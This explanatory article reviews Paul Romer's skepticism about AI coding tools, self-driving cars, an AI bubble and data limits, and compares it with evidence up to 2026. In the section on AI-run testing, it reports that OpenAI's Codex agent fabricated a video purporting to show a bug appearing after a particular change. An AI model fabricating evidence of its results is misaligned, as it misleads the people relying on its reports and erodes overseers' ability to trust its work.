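# Paul Romer's skepticism about large language models and AI hype

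## Romer's background and the 2023 criticism of AI coding claims

Paul Romer is an American economist who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics with William Nordhaus. Romer won his half for work on how market economies produce new ideas and grow from them. Since 2023 he has been a prominent skeptic of technology companies' claims about artificial intelligence. His doubts began with whether AI can write computer code and later extended to self-driving cars, share prices and the reliability of chatbots.

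The programs at issue are mostly large language models (LLMs), the kind behind ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. An LLM is trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the start of a sentence, it computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that might follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the continuations people actually wrote get high probabilities. Code is also text, and public archives hold enormous amounts of it, so a model can continue a half-written program much as it continues a half-written letter. This basic procedure does not include running the code to check whether it works.

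Romer came to the subject with some experience of software. In 2000 he founded Aplia, a company that sold online homework and exercises for college courses. He also writes code. In a 2024 podcast, MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Hype and Skepticism*, he said he had wanted to be a software developer for most of his life and had spent five years playing at it. He was chief economist of the World Bank from autumn 2016 to January 2018 and has been a professor at Boston College since 2023.

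### Ideas and growth

Romer became known for his 1990 paper, *Endogenous Technological Change*. Earlier growth models mostly treated technology as something that comes from outside the economy. Romer modeled it as something people within the economy produce for profit.

Romer starts from the premise that ideas are nonrival: any number of people can use one at once without using it up. Bakers have to take turns with an oven, but they can all follow the same recipe at the same time. Software is close to a pure case, since it costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy. If competition pushed the price of a recipe down to the cost of copying it, nobody would earn back the cost of inventing it. So in his model, inventors hold patents, or something like them, and earn monopoly profits.

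One equation drives the growth:

new ideas per year = δ × researchers × existing ideas

Here δ is a constant that measures how productive research is. Suppose an economy has 1,000 ideas and 100 researchers, and δ is 0.0002. In the first year it gains 0.0002 × 100 × 1,000 = 20 ideas, which is growth of 2%. The next year the same 100 people start from 1,020 ideas and find 20.4 more, again 2%. Growth doesn't slow because each researcher can use all earlier ideas without using them up. With 200 researchers the rate would be 4% permanently. The economist Charles Jones objected to this last implication in 1995, because the number of researchers had risen several times over since 1950 and growth rates had not. In many later models, ideas get harder to find as the stock grows.

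In Romer's model, only people do research, and their time is rival, meaning that an hour spent on one problem can't be spent on another. A program that could do a researcher's or programmer's work would be labour that its owner could copy at will, so a growth theorist has no reason to think it unimportant. In 2023, Romer objected that no such program existed.

Romer doubted the technology industry's claims about how fast things would change even before ChatGPT. Soon after he started at the World Bank in 2016, an interviewer for Centre for Public Impact's *Making waves* asked him about automation and the millions of jobs it might take. Romer granted that entry-level factory work might disappear and that poor countries would then need another way for unskilled people to learn on the job. But he said he had spent enough time in Silicon Valley to be "a little more sceptical about the claims ...".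 He called AI valuable, and added that a lot of productivity growth can come simply from getting people to work together better, which he had seen at his own start-up and at the Bank.

### The ChatGPT leak

In late March 2023, Romer published a short post on his website titled *If your AI is so great at coding, why is your software so buggy?* It discussed an embarrassing data leak at OpenAI. The post is undated, but the archive on his site lists it under 2023. Romer wrote that OpenAI had disclosed the leak the previous week, and CoinGape's *OpenAI'S Investigation Report On ChatGPT Bug* (2023) covered the disclosure on 24 March, so the post probably dates from the week of 27 March.

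OpenAI explained the fault in *March 20 ChatGPT outage*. To avoid querying its main database for every request, the company kept user information in a cache, which its servers accessed through an open-source library called redis-py. The library kept a pool of open connections that requests shared, and each connection returned replies in the order it received queries. If a server cancelled a request after sending the query but before receiving the reply, the reply stayed on the connection, and the next request to use that connection received it. Usually this caused an error and the user had to try again. Occasionally the leftover reply was the type of data the server expected, and one customer saw another's details.

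At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed the names, email addresses, payment addresses, card expiry dates and last four card digits of 1.2% of active paying subscribers. OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached a stranger.

In Romer's account, OpenAI's registration software mixed people up, an error he finds odd because many other companies' registration software avoids it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had blamed an open-source library. Romer asks why, if OpenAI's systems could read and write code, its developers had not used them to scan the library for bugs or write a correct replacement in-house. He thinks this question is more dangerous for those who profit from the hype than the question of why the registration software failed. His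 answer is that only someone who vastly overestimates such systems would expect the developers to have used them this way.

This inference is fairly loose. OpenAI might have had a tool that could find the bug but never run it on redis-py. GPT-4, its strongest public model, had been out for six days. The bug also appeared only when a cancellation fell within a narrow window of time, so the library's maintainers and users had missed it too. The post's better evidence comes from using an AI coding tool.

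### Copilot and the golden retriever

That tool was Copilot, an assistant from GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code. It used a model licensed from OpenAI to suggest code as programmers worked in their editor. Romer cites GitHub's documentation, which warned that Copilot did not test its suggestions and that the code might not work or even make sense. In his view, Copilot lacked superhuman skill, the skill of an average developer, and even that of a high school student who knows how to check a language's documentation. Some of its suggestions, he says, would break a user's program. He describes it as "less like a copilot than an overeager golden retriever" that fetches bits of code and leaves its owner to work out what to do with them.

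In the comparison, Romer would be impressed by a dog that could pick out slips of paper with "file" and "variable" on them from a print-out of millions of lines. He would not expect it to understand the words or assemble the slips into a coherent program. He also would not ask it to read a long program, infer what it does, and warn him where that differs from what it is supposed to do, which is the skill OpenAI had needed in March.

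Much of this was true of Copilot in early 2023. It proposed code but did not run it, so the user had to check it. The comparison to a high school student is probably unfair. In a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers with Copilot wrote a small web server in less than half the time that others needed. Copilot was therefore useful, at least for a small, well-defined job started from scratch, which is where a tool that is good at retrieving code helps most.

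In the same month, another economist, Bryan Caplan, drew the opposite lesson. He had bet that AI would not soon earn top marks on his economics exams. According to Aaronson's *On overexcitable children*, Caplan publicly admitted he was wrong once GPT-4 appeared. Caplan was judging exam answers and Romer was judging code, so both could have been right about what they saw, but they disagreed about where AI was heading.

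Microsoft had licensed OpenAI's systems, so the public might expect Microsoft's software to stop having security holes and needing endless patches. Romer wrote that OpenAI's bug showed that people should expect no departure from the status quo. Drawing on the internet and cryptocurrency booms, he ended the post by predicting lots of hype, a few new billionaires, and profound disappointment for everyone else, who would be left to deal with predatory new business strategies. The hype and the billionaires are weak tests of his forecast, since almost any technology boom produces both. His predictions that people would be disappointed and that software would stay the same are better tests because they could turn out false.

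Romer was just as critical a year later. When the podcast hosts asked him for the biggest misconception people have about AI, he replied, "The idea that AI can write software." He added that this was claiming way too much.

### The record to 2026

By then the tools were changing. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software over many steps with little supervision. Unlike the Copilot of 2023, it can run its code, read the error and try again. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real problems reported in software projects, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, according to the Stanford figures in VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*.

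Such scores can be misleading. Jackson and Meng (2026), in *challenges of AI-based software development*, describe a follow-up study of the original SWE-bench. In 33% of the successful fixes, the solution already appeared in the problem report, and another 31% passed only because the tests were incomplete. Most of the problems were also older than the models' training data. GPT-4's success rate fell to 0.55% once all this was taken into account. GPT-4 is an old model, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it is a good reason to look at whole working programs instead.

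The clearest example is the rewrite of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes moving its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 in AI use. (Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025 and makes Claude, the model that did the work.) Sumner estimates that three engineers would have taken about a year to do the job by hand. Around 64 copies of Claude worked at a time. One copy would write a piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the changes and not the reasoning behind them, were told to find out why it was wrong.

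One of the errors that these reviewers caught bears directly on Romer's dog. The new code passed a connection to another component to close later but freed the connection's memory immediately, so the component would have used memory that no longer belonged to it. The code compiled and looked fine. Spotting the error meant inferring what the program would do and comparing that with what it should do. The error also involved the order of events, loosely like the one in redis-py, though that does not prove an agent would have found the 2023 bug.

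The finished version passed Bun's whole test suite, more than a million checks, with no test removed. It introduced 19 known bugs, since corrected, and fixed 128 old ones. In one test, after 2,000 runs of a routine job, the old version had used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to "do nothing and keep fixing the bugs" one at a time, forever. Romer had expected roughly that status quo to last.

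It was still a favourable case, because the old program and its tests defined a right answer for nearly everything, which few software projects have at the start. Sumner also spent three hours planning with Claude and most of the 11 days supervising the process. Even so, several of the new faults came from lines that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently, a mistake one would expect from a system that matches patterns. The translation of half a million lines refutes the claim that agents cannot assemble a coherent program, but it does not settle how well they design something new.

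People now routinely do what Romer proposed as a test, scanning open-source software for bugs. After the rewrite, Sumner's team set up a fuzzer, a program that feeds software machine-generated inputs until something breaks. It passes each failure to Claude, which reproduces the bug and proposes a fix for a person to review. This had produced about 15 fixes by July 2026. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu reports that two programmers who tried this kind of AI-run testing found faults in their own code and, with fairly little effort, in the major web browsers, other open-source projects and the HTML specification, the document that defines how web pages work.

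Luu, a software engineer who spent a decade at a chip company with unusually strict testing, has found that models write poor tests by default, and that simply asking a model to look for bugs usually works less well than having it build a fuzzer. In 2025 Luu asked OpenAI's Codex agent to find the change that had introduced a certain bug. After several wrong answers, the agent produced a video of the bug appearing after one particular change, but it had fabricated the video in an artificial browser environment built to show the bug. Luu also relays the frustration of a programmer who spent a day sorting through security reports that Anthropic had generated with its Mythos model. Some described real vulnerabilities, but many were false alarms. Luu's own setup, which used a weaker model and repeated independent checks, steadily found bugs, with no known false positives. How people check a model's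 work seems to matter at least as much as which model they use.

OpenAI has meanwhile answered the question in Romer's title in its own way, by having its staff use the tools heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how far coding agents speed up the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

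| Work given to agents | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% in October 2026, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25%, August to mid-October |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise does not reliably measure ability. The differences between kinds of work are more useful here. Agents are good at monitoring for problems but still fail three times in four at writing the code that puts a model into service. The 2023 leak was also in server software, though of a different sort. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, judge from tests of public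 models that the abilities useful for AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure.

### Review, bugs and trust

Romer's complaint that AI coding tools leave the owner with a mess to deal with has held up best. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms using records of 300 million work events, such as code changes, task tickets and meetings. Firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare how work changed at firms that had adopted them and firms that had not yet done so. Coding productivity rose with both simple assistants and agents, but software output rose by less. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it is accepted. Reviewers took longer, made more comments and sent more changes back for revision.

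A French news article on the study, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, puts the increase in review time at 49% and says that the delay wipes out the gains entirely. In their own summary, Chen and Stratton write only that the gains do not fully pass through to output, so some of the gains may still do so.

Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes a similar experience. In January 2026, a senior engineer was delighted with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and guessed that it cut a week's task to two days. Months later, features written with it had crashed the company's product twice, and the engineer's boss had threatened dismissal if it happened again. The faults were hard to spot, and carefully reviewing code one did not write is tedious and easy to skip. The engineer went back to programming mostly by hand. This is one person's experience, and some of Newport's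 readers replied that their own AI-written programs had run for months without unusual trouble, mostly on new projects rather than old and tangled ones.

Some developers think software in general has got worse. Mario Zechner, who built a coding agent called Pi, told The Wall Street Journal that software is now "very, very buggy compared to before". Luu also runs into more bugs than a decade ago. These are impressions, and nobody quoted here has a count that separates the effect of AI from other changes in those years. Still, Romer was right that bugs and patches would persist, although his reason, that machines could not write or check code, has not held up. A different problem is that agents now produce code faster than people can review it. Luu thinks that better automatic testing might help because a given standard of quality takes less effort to reach than ever.

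The profound disappointment is less evident among people who use these tools at work. Newport surveyed more than 300 developers last winter, and most had moved from writing code to instructing agents. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher, asked a hypothetical question, would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep them. Yet the economist Brad DeLong, introducing a repost of Perrone's *AI Coding Tools*, writes that use of coding agents is high but trust in them is very low, and rightly so.

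## Self-driving cars and the case for tools that assist people, 2024

Romer remarked only briefly that AI cannot write software during a half-hour episode of MIT Sloan Management Review's podcast on 14 May 2024. Most of the episode dealt with the wider question of whether machines will take over whole jobs or mainly help the people who do them. One host, Sam Ransbotham, teaches analytics at Boston College, where Romer also works. The other, Shervin Khodabandeh, helps lead the AI business of the consulting firm BCG.

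Ransbotham began by asking where AI belongs on a scale that runs from fire and the wheel down to the Segway and Clippy, Microsoft's unpopular animated paper clip. Romer replied that the real revolution was in sensors and devices and was coming out of the war in Ukraine. A person sees data from many sensors and decides what to do, and software turns the decision into action. To show how big the change was, he said that the US Marines had given up on the tank and were considering electric motorcycles and portable missiles. He expected incredible things from this sort of technology, but disappointment from the sort where people "turn it over to the machine and let go".

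### Fast starts and rare cases

Romer argues that when a new technology improves quickly at first, people expect that pace to continue and fail to see how soon diminishing returns will set in. With self-driving cars, he said, the trouble came from edge cases, the few rare situations that are hard to anticipate and solve.

Romer gave no numbers, but an invented example shows how this could work. Suppose the nth most common kind of road situation occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/n². A car that has mastered the ten most common kinds can handle about 94% of what it meets. Reaching 99.4% takes a hundred kinds, and reaching 99.94% takes a thousand. Progress looks rapid in the first months, but after that, each tenfold cut in failures requires mastering ten times as many kinds.

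The example assumes that the car has to learn each kind separately, which may not be true. A person who has never seen a sofa on a freeway will still brake for one. If machines can generalise like that, the last stretch of development will take less time. Romer's argument is a reason to expect a delay, but it doesn't show how long the delay will last or that it will be permanent.

Romer suggested a practical test, which is to ignore the speed of progress and look for jobs that no longer need people. Stern Strategy Group, an agency that represents him as a speaker, describes a similar reaction to promoters who say that AI is close to being sentient: "close only counts in horseshoes and hand grenades". In the podcast, his best candidate for a job that AI could do alone was speech transcription. He found Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text program, very nearly good enough to use without supervision,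 but he still had to fix mistakes. A wrong word in a transcript does little harm and can be corrected later, which makes transcription more forgiving of mistakes than driving.

Romer expected most work to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person takes part in doing the task and uses the machine as a tool. He thought the person would be necessary "just to get the job done", which is a more basic reason than the ones people often give, such as ethics or the need for someone to supervise the machine.

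Self-driving cars were Romer's main evidence. He said they were supposed to be AI's killer application and were "turning out to be a bust". Apple had recently cancelled its car project after investing a lot in it, and he took this to mean that Apple saw no money in the business. He made an exception for new, restricted settings, such as the fields where John Deere's autonomous tractors might work.

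Khodabandeh thought Romer was underestimating the pace of AI progress. He said computer vision took perhaps ten years to overtake people, while programs that summarise books or create images took only a year or two. He accepted that AI could not replace people completely, but he expected "a lot less of a human in the loop", so the two disagreed mostly about how much of a person's time a job would still take. He predicted that in maybe five or ten years, autonomous vehicles would make far fewer errors and cause far fewer deaths overall than human drivers. Ransbotham added that autonomous vehicles should be compared with real drivers, who caused about 43,000 deaths in the US the previous year, and that long-haul trucking looked much easier to automate than driving on Boston's narrow streets.

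Romer answered that "voters are not going to accept machines that kill people", even if the machines are safer on average. He compared them to planes. Flying is already much safer than going by bus or train, and one could argue that airlines make it too safe, but the public clearly does not want more dangerous planes.

The comparison with planes suggests that the public will hold driverless cars to a far stricter standard than human drivers, not that it will refuse them. Planes do occasionally kill people, and voters accept them because such deaths are extremely rare.

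### The record of driverless taxis

At the end of the episode, Romer suggested that the hosts have him back in a year to see how things had gone. On self-driving cars, they had gone against him. *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh) reports that Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was providing 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, the month of the podcast. According to FutureSearch, the figure was 250,000 by April 2025 and 500,000 by late March 2026. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counts 14 cities with a public service by September 2026.

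Growth has since slowed, at least in Waymo's public statements. Its *2025 year in review* (2025) set out a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. FutureSearch notes that on 17 November 2026 a spokesperson still said "over half a million", much the same as in March. Rides could have grown somewhat without that phrase changing. In California, where the state publishes counts, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds about 357,000 rides a week in September, up 50% on a year earlier but only 8% above April.

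The best independent evidence on safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, could not compare reported crashes directly, because companies with driverless cars had to report almost any contact to the federal government throughout the study period, while people fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers took the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, and read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes to judge whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, and 64 of those crashes involved a Waymo with no driver.

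They then compared those 64 crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles, with police records for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. They excluded freeways, where driverless Waymos did not yet operate.

| Crashes per million miles, 2021–2024 | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four cities | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
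| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| Crashes with injuries, all four cities | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

The Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. The overall gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% lower. The injury figure somewhat overstates Waymo's safety advantage, because about half of its cars in these crashes had nobody inside to get hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the study does not show that Waymo is safer than a careful driver. The study covers only Waymo because no other company publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate.

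Most of those driverless miles date from 2024, so Khodabandeh's forecast for five or ten years ahead was already close to true for crashes and injuries in these cities when he made it. Deaths are harder to judge because, at the human rate in the study, drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so Waymo's having none means little. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the human benchmark, a 95% reduction, over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company has an interest in the result, but it lists the federal reports it used so that other researchers can repeat the calculation.

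Romer's point about rare cases has held up better than his verdict on the industry. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had driven into construction zones. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, quotes the phrase "an imminent hazard to public safety" and reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. Waymo had already stopped using freeways for more than two months that year, until the end of July. Roadworks are not especially rare, but they still took Waymo's cars off freeways six years after the company opened its service to the public in Phoenix.

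Waymo also employs remote staff who help its cars when needed. Hubbard reports that its cars in California stopped for such help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4 times per 100 rides, or roughly once every 200 miles, and the rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Strictly speaking, Romer was right that the job still needs people. But a taxi driver works for the whole of every ride, and Waymo's remote staff help only occasionally, so Khodabandeh's "a lot less" is a more accurate description.

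Romer also asked whether there is money in the business, which ride counts don't measure. In California that quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles had no passenger, up from 41.1% the quarter before.

Two crashes support what Romer says about voters. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut programs down. "Bust" was a fair description of Apple, Uber and Cruise. In an early 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, and about six in ten said they were afraid to ride in one.

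Still, officials have mostly let Waymo grow. California approved a large expansion in August 2026, three months before the freeway ban, and the ban left the service running on other roads. Some officials now openly reject the double standard that Romer described. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Romer might reply that voters are entitled to feel that way. So far, though, voters have tolerated the cars as long as serious crashes stay rare, roughly as they do with planes.

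### Jobs and skills

Romer's preference for tools that assist people was also a view about policy. He told MIT Sloan Management Review's hosts that he had once called himself the most optimistic economist he knew. In the 1980s, when others worried about limits to growth, he said that technology could "go like gangbusters", and he thinks he was more or less right. But he had not foreseen how unequally the US would share the gains. The evidence that disturbed him most was that life expectancy had risen for Americans with college degrees but had stalled or even fallen for those with only a high school education.

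Romer suggested that the government could change firms' choices by subsidising the employment of manufacturing workers, taxing higher earners to subsidise lower-paid ones, or taxing machines (even transistors) and spending the revenue on wages. Suppose a worker costs a firm $50,000 a year and a machine could do the same job for $45,000. The firm would buy the machine, but a $6,000 subsidy would reduce the worker's cost to $44,000, and the firm would keep the worker. A $6,000 tax on the machine would have the same effect on this choice while raising revenue instead of spending it.

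The usual objection is that society then pays $50,000 for something it could have had for $45,000. Romer did not answer this directly, but his remarks on skills suggest the reply that a job also trains the worker. At the World Bank he began to focus on how much people learn at work. A year in school teaches a person more than a year in a job, but far more people are in jobs. If school teaches three times as much per year and there are three workers for every student, school and work produce equal amounts of skill, and Romer thought a typical society was near that point. A firm that replaces a beginner with a machine saves on wages, but its accounts do not include the skill the beginner would have gained and perhaps taken to another employer. Romer called the effect on learning at work one of his biggest concerns about some uses of AI.

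*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) gives some support to the case for tools that assist people. The researchers used records for millions of US workers from ADP, which runs payroll for other firms. From late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The researchers also used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to group occupations by how people used AI in them. Employment of young people fell where AI mostly did the task itself, but not where it mostly helped someone do it.

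That is close to the distinction Romer drew between replacement and assistance, and the losses fell on beginners, who have the most to learn at work. The study is not an experiment, however, so the losses may have other causes. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose in the same years. Comparing young and older workers within the same firm accounts for shocks that affected the whole firm, but not for those that affected beginners most.

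### Learning with AI

Romer was most hopeful about education. He said he had some confidence in optimists such as Sal Khan, whose Khan Academy offers free lessons online, and in the language app Duolingo, which his wife uses a lot. But he worried that the successes seemed to come mainly from people who were already good at learning. He wanted AI to help the bottom half of the class, with careful measurement of whether it worked, and he wished schools would take this as seriously as the military takes its own technology. He said armed forces "know they can't survive on hype".

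Romer thought ChatGPT was harming his own students. They asked it one question after another about the programming language Python, when they would have learned more from reading good documentation and seeing the big picture.

Two experiments have since tested this kind of worry. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints their teachers had helped design but withheld the answers, and some with only their books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised marks by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes, while the tutoring group scored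 about the same as the books group. The tutoring version's design removed the harm, but its gains in practice did not carry over to the exam, so this was not yet the improvement Romer had in mind.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied something even closer to Romer's complaint about Python. In their experiment at Anthropic, 52 programmers, mostly junior, had to learn an unfamiliar Python library, and half of them could use an AI assistant. That half finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, but averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just done, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need to check an AI system's code. Some users of the assistant did well, mostly those who asked it to explain things. But participants chose how to use it, so the good scores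 may reflect differences between the people rather than the way they used the assistant.

Both experiments were short and measured what people could do without AI soon afterwards. That ability may matter less if AI is always available. Romer would presumably answer that a person who has to stay involved needs to know enough to be useful.

### Steering technology before slowing it

The hosts asked whether governments should go further and forbid some uses of AI. Romer wanted to point technology in a better direction, especially toward education, before trying to hold it back. "I haven't gotten to that point yet," he said of slowing innovation down, but he could imagine getting there. He said technology for its own sake was not "the be-all and end-all", and he would readily slow it if the alternative were losing democracy and the rule of law. By 2025, he wished that someone had stopped LLMs.

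In 2024 Romer was less sure that anyone could slow discovery, even if voters wanted to. Ransbotham, who had worked with United Nations weapons inspectors, pointed out that rules on weapons and food rely on physical goods that inspectors can examine and control. Romer said he had been thinking the same thing. His growth theory gives a reason for the doubt, since any number of people can use an idea at once and a ban has to reach all of them. Taxes and subsidies avoid part of this problem because a factory and its payroll are in one place, where a government can find them.

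## The May 2024 warning of an AI bubble and what followed

On 29 May 2024, two weeks after the podcast, Romer told Bloomberg TV at a UBS investor conference in Hong Kong that there was "way too much confidence about the future trajectory of AI". According to The Star's *Nobel laureate Romer says AI hype risks repeat of crypto bubble*, which carries Bloomberg's report, he argued that AI had improved because companies added computing power and trained their models on large amounts of data. Computing power was easy to add, since it was "just more machines, more chips", but he expected data to run short. He again used self-driving cars as a cautionary example. He predicted that in two years people would look back and think that "it really was a bubble, we overestimated where it was going".

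Business Insider's *AI mania is just 'typical bubble hype' like the crypto craze* (2024) reports that Paul Romer expected progress to "slow down a lot". He said there had been a solid consensus a couple of years earlier that cryptocurrencies would change everything, and that it vanished without anyone asking why people had been so confident.

Romer also told the South China Morning Post that digital technology had not brought "this new era of much more rapid productivity growth" in the past, and said, "I doubt that it's going to do it now". Stern Strategy Group was quoting the remark by February 2025.

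The press mostly repeated the warning without testing it. Business Insider paired Romer's warning with one from Gary Kaltbaum, a money manager who worried that a few AI shares were rising while much of the market struggled. CoinGape's *Crypto-Like Bubble Possible In AI Says Nobel Laureate Romer* raised the possibility that AI coins, cryptocurrencies with some connection to AI, would suffer. Their total value fell only 0.58% that day, to $40.63 billion. None of these articles quotes an AI researcher on whether data would run short. Romer had complained of people trying to "cash in on the latest trend", but his skepticism is also marketed. gspeakers' *Paul Romer keynote speaker* offers a talk called "Don't Fall for the AI Hype".

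Romer made three claims: that AI would improve more slowly, that people would soon see the boom as a bubble, and that productivity would not surge. Some of these could prove right and others wrong. The internet changed how people work and shop, yet the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy US share index, still lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002.

### Crypto and looting

Around November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange FTX collapsed, Romer wrote a post titled *Looting as the Endgame of the Entirely Predictable Crypto Collapse*. He said the US savings and loan crisis of the 1980s had taught him all he needed to know about crypto's troubles, and he pointed readers to a paper he had written on that crisis with the economist George Akerlof. (Savings and loans are banks that mainly lend for homes.)

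Akerlof and Romer (1993) argue in *Looting* that owners can profit by bankrupting their own firm if someone else has promised to cover its debts. Let V be what the firm is truly worth and M the most that the owners can pay themselves. If M is less than V, they do best by running the firm well. If M is greater than V, they do best by borrowing, paying themselves M and defaulting.

If a thrift is worth $10 million and the rules limit payouts to $6 million, the owner has no reason to wreck it, because the other $4 million is the owner's too. But if lax accounting allows payouts of $15 million, the owner can borrow to fund the payout, default, and come out $5 million ahead. The thrift's future earnings are then worth nothing to the owner. Even a loan that will lose $40 million becomes attractive if its paper profits raise the permitted payout by $1 million. The government bears the loss, so looting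 can destroy far more than the looters gain.

Akerlof and Romer argue that reckless gambling, economists' usual explanation for the crisis, doesn't account for how some thrifts behaved. A gambler wants the bet to pay off and would at least check who was borrowing, but these thrifts didn't bother to have borrowers fill out applications. In one of their examples, the Southmark Corporation gave a thrift it owned a group of companies in exchange for real estate in 1988. An investment bank had valued the companies at $140.6 million, but by 1990 they were clearly worth less than nothing.

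Crypto fits this model only loosely. The model requires a guarantor, because private lenders would otherwise be expected to stop lending to people who rob them, and no government had guaranteed customers' money at FTX. Romer describes crypto's promoters as good at obfuscation, which may have had a similar effect by stopping customers from seeing the risk.

According to press reports, Romer objected only to the hype about AI. He did not accuse AI companies of looting, which would mean taking money out of them. The largest have instead been spending heavily on data centres.

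Crypto also recovered for a while. Bitcoin rose from about $16,000 in November 2022 to about $67,600 on the day of Romer's interview, and peaked at about $126,000 in October 2025. By 2 December 2026 it had fallen to $59,818, down from $91,288 a year before, according to *Current price of Bitcoin for December 2, 2026* (Hostetler, 2026). The next day it dropped by as much as 14% after a warning from US security authorities raised fears about encryption, according to Hedgeweek's *Bitcoin plunges 14% as US security warning raises encryption fears*. *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026) puts the low on 5 December at $43,303, about two thirds below the peak.

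Nouriel Roubini, the economist known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, is at least as hostile to crypto as Romer. He objects in *The Coming Crypto Apocalypse* that it has no income stream and no real-world use. El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender, yet it accounts for less than 5% of transactions there. The only great success he grants crypto is the stablecoin, a digital version of ordinary money. But Roubini is optimistic about AI. Ma reports in *US, China seen as top AI beneficiaries in new growth forecast* that he treats it as a long-term driver of growth rather than a bubble. Most of his objections to crypto don't apply to AI, since businesses pay for it and use it in their work. Crypto shows that a confident crowd can be wrong, but that doesn't help much in judging whether the crowd is wrong about AI.

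### The data limit

Many researchers shared Romer's worry about data in 2024. That June, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

By a common rule of thumb, a language model needed about 20 words or word fragments of training text for each of its internal numbers. A model ten times larger therefore needed ten times as much text and about a hundred times as much computation. Companies can buy more chips for the computation, but the internet contains a limited amount of text.

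Developers got around much of this problem in three ways. One was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely. If a model solves a mathematics problem in 5 of 64 attempts, those 5 solutions are training material that nobody had to write. Developers also trained models on synthetic data, which is text produced by other models, such as exercises based on a textbook chapter. This data requires careful filtering because a model can learn another model's mistakes. Finally, they let models do more computation per answer, either by writing out their reasoning at length before replying or by trying a question several times.

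OpenAI used both reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before answering in o1, released in September 2024, less than four months after Romer's interview. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. Without further training, o1 reached 83% when it tried each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer.

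Romer had treated computing power as easy to add and data as the fixed limit. These methods use computing power to make up for missing data. They work best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Business plans and legal advice are much harder to check automatically, so the data limit may still matter more for such work.

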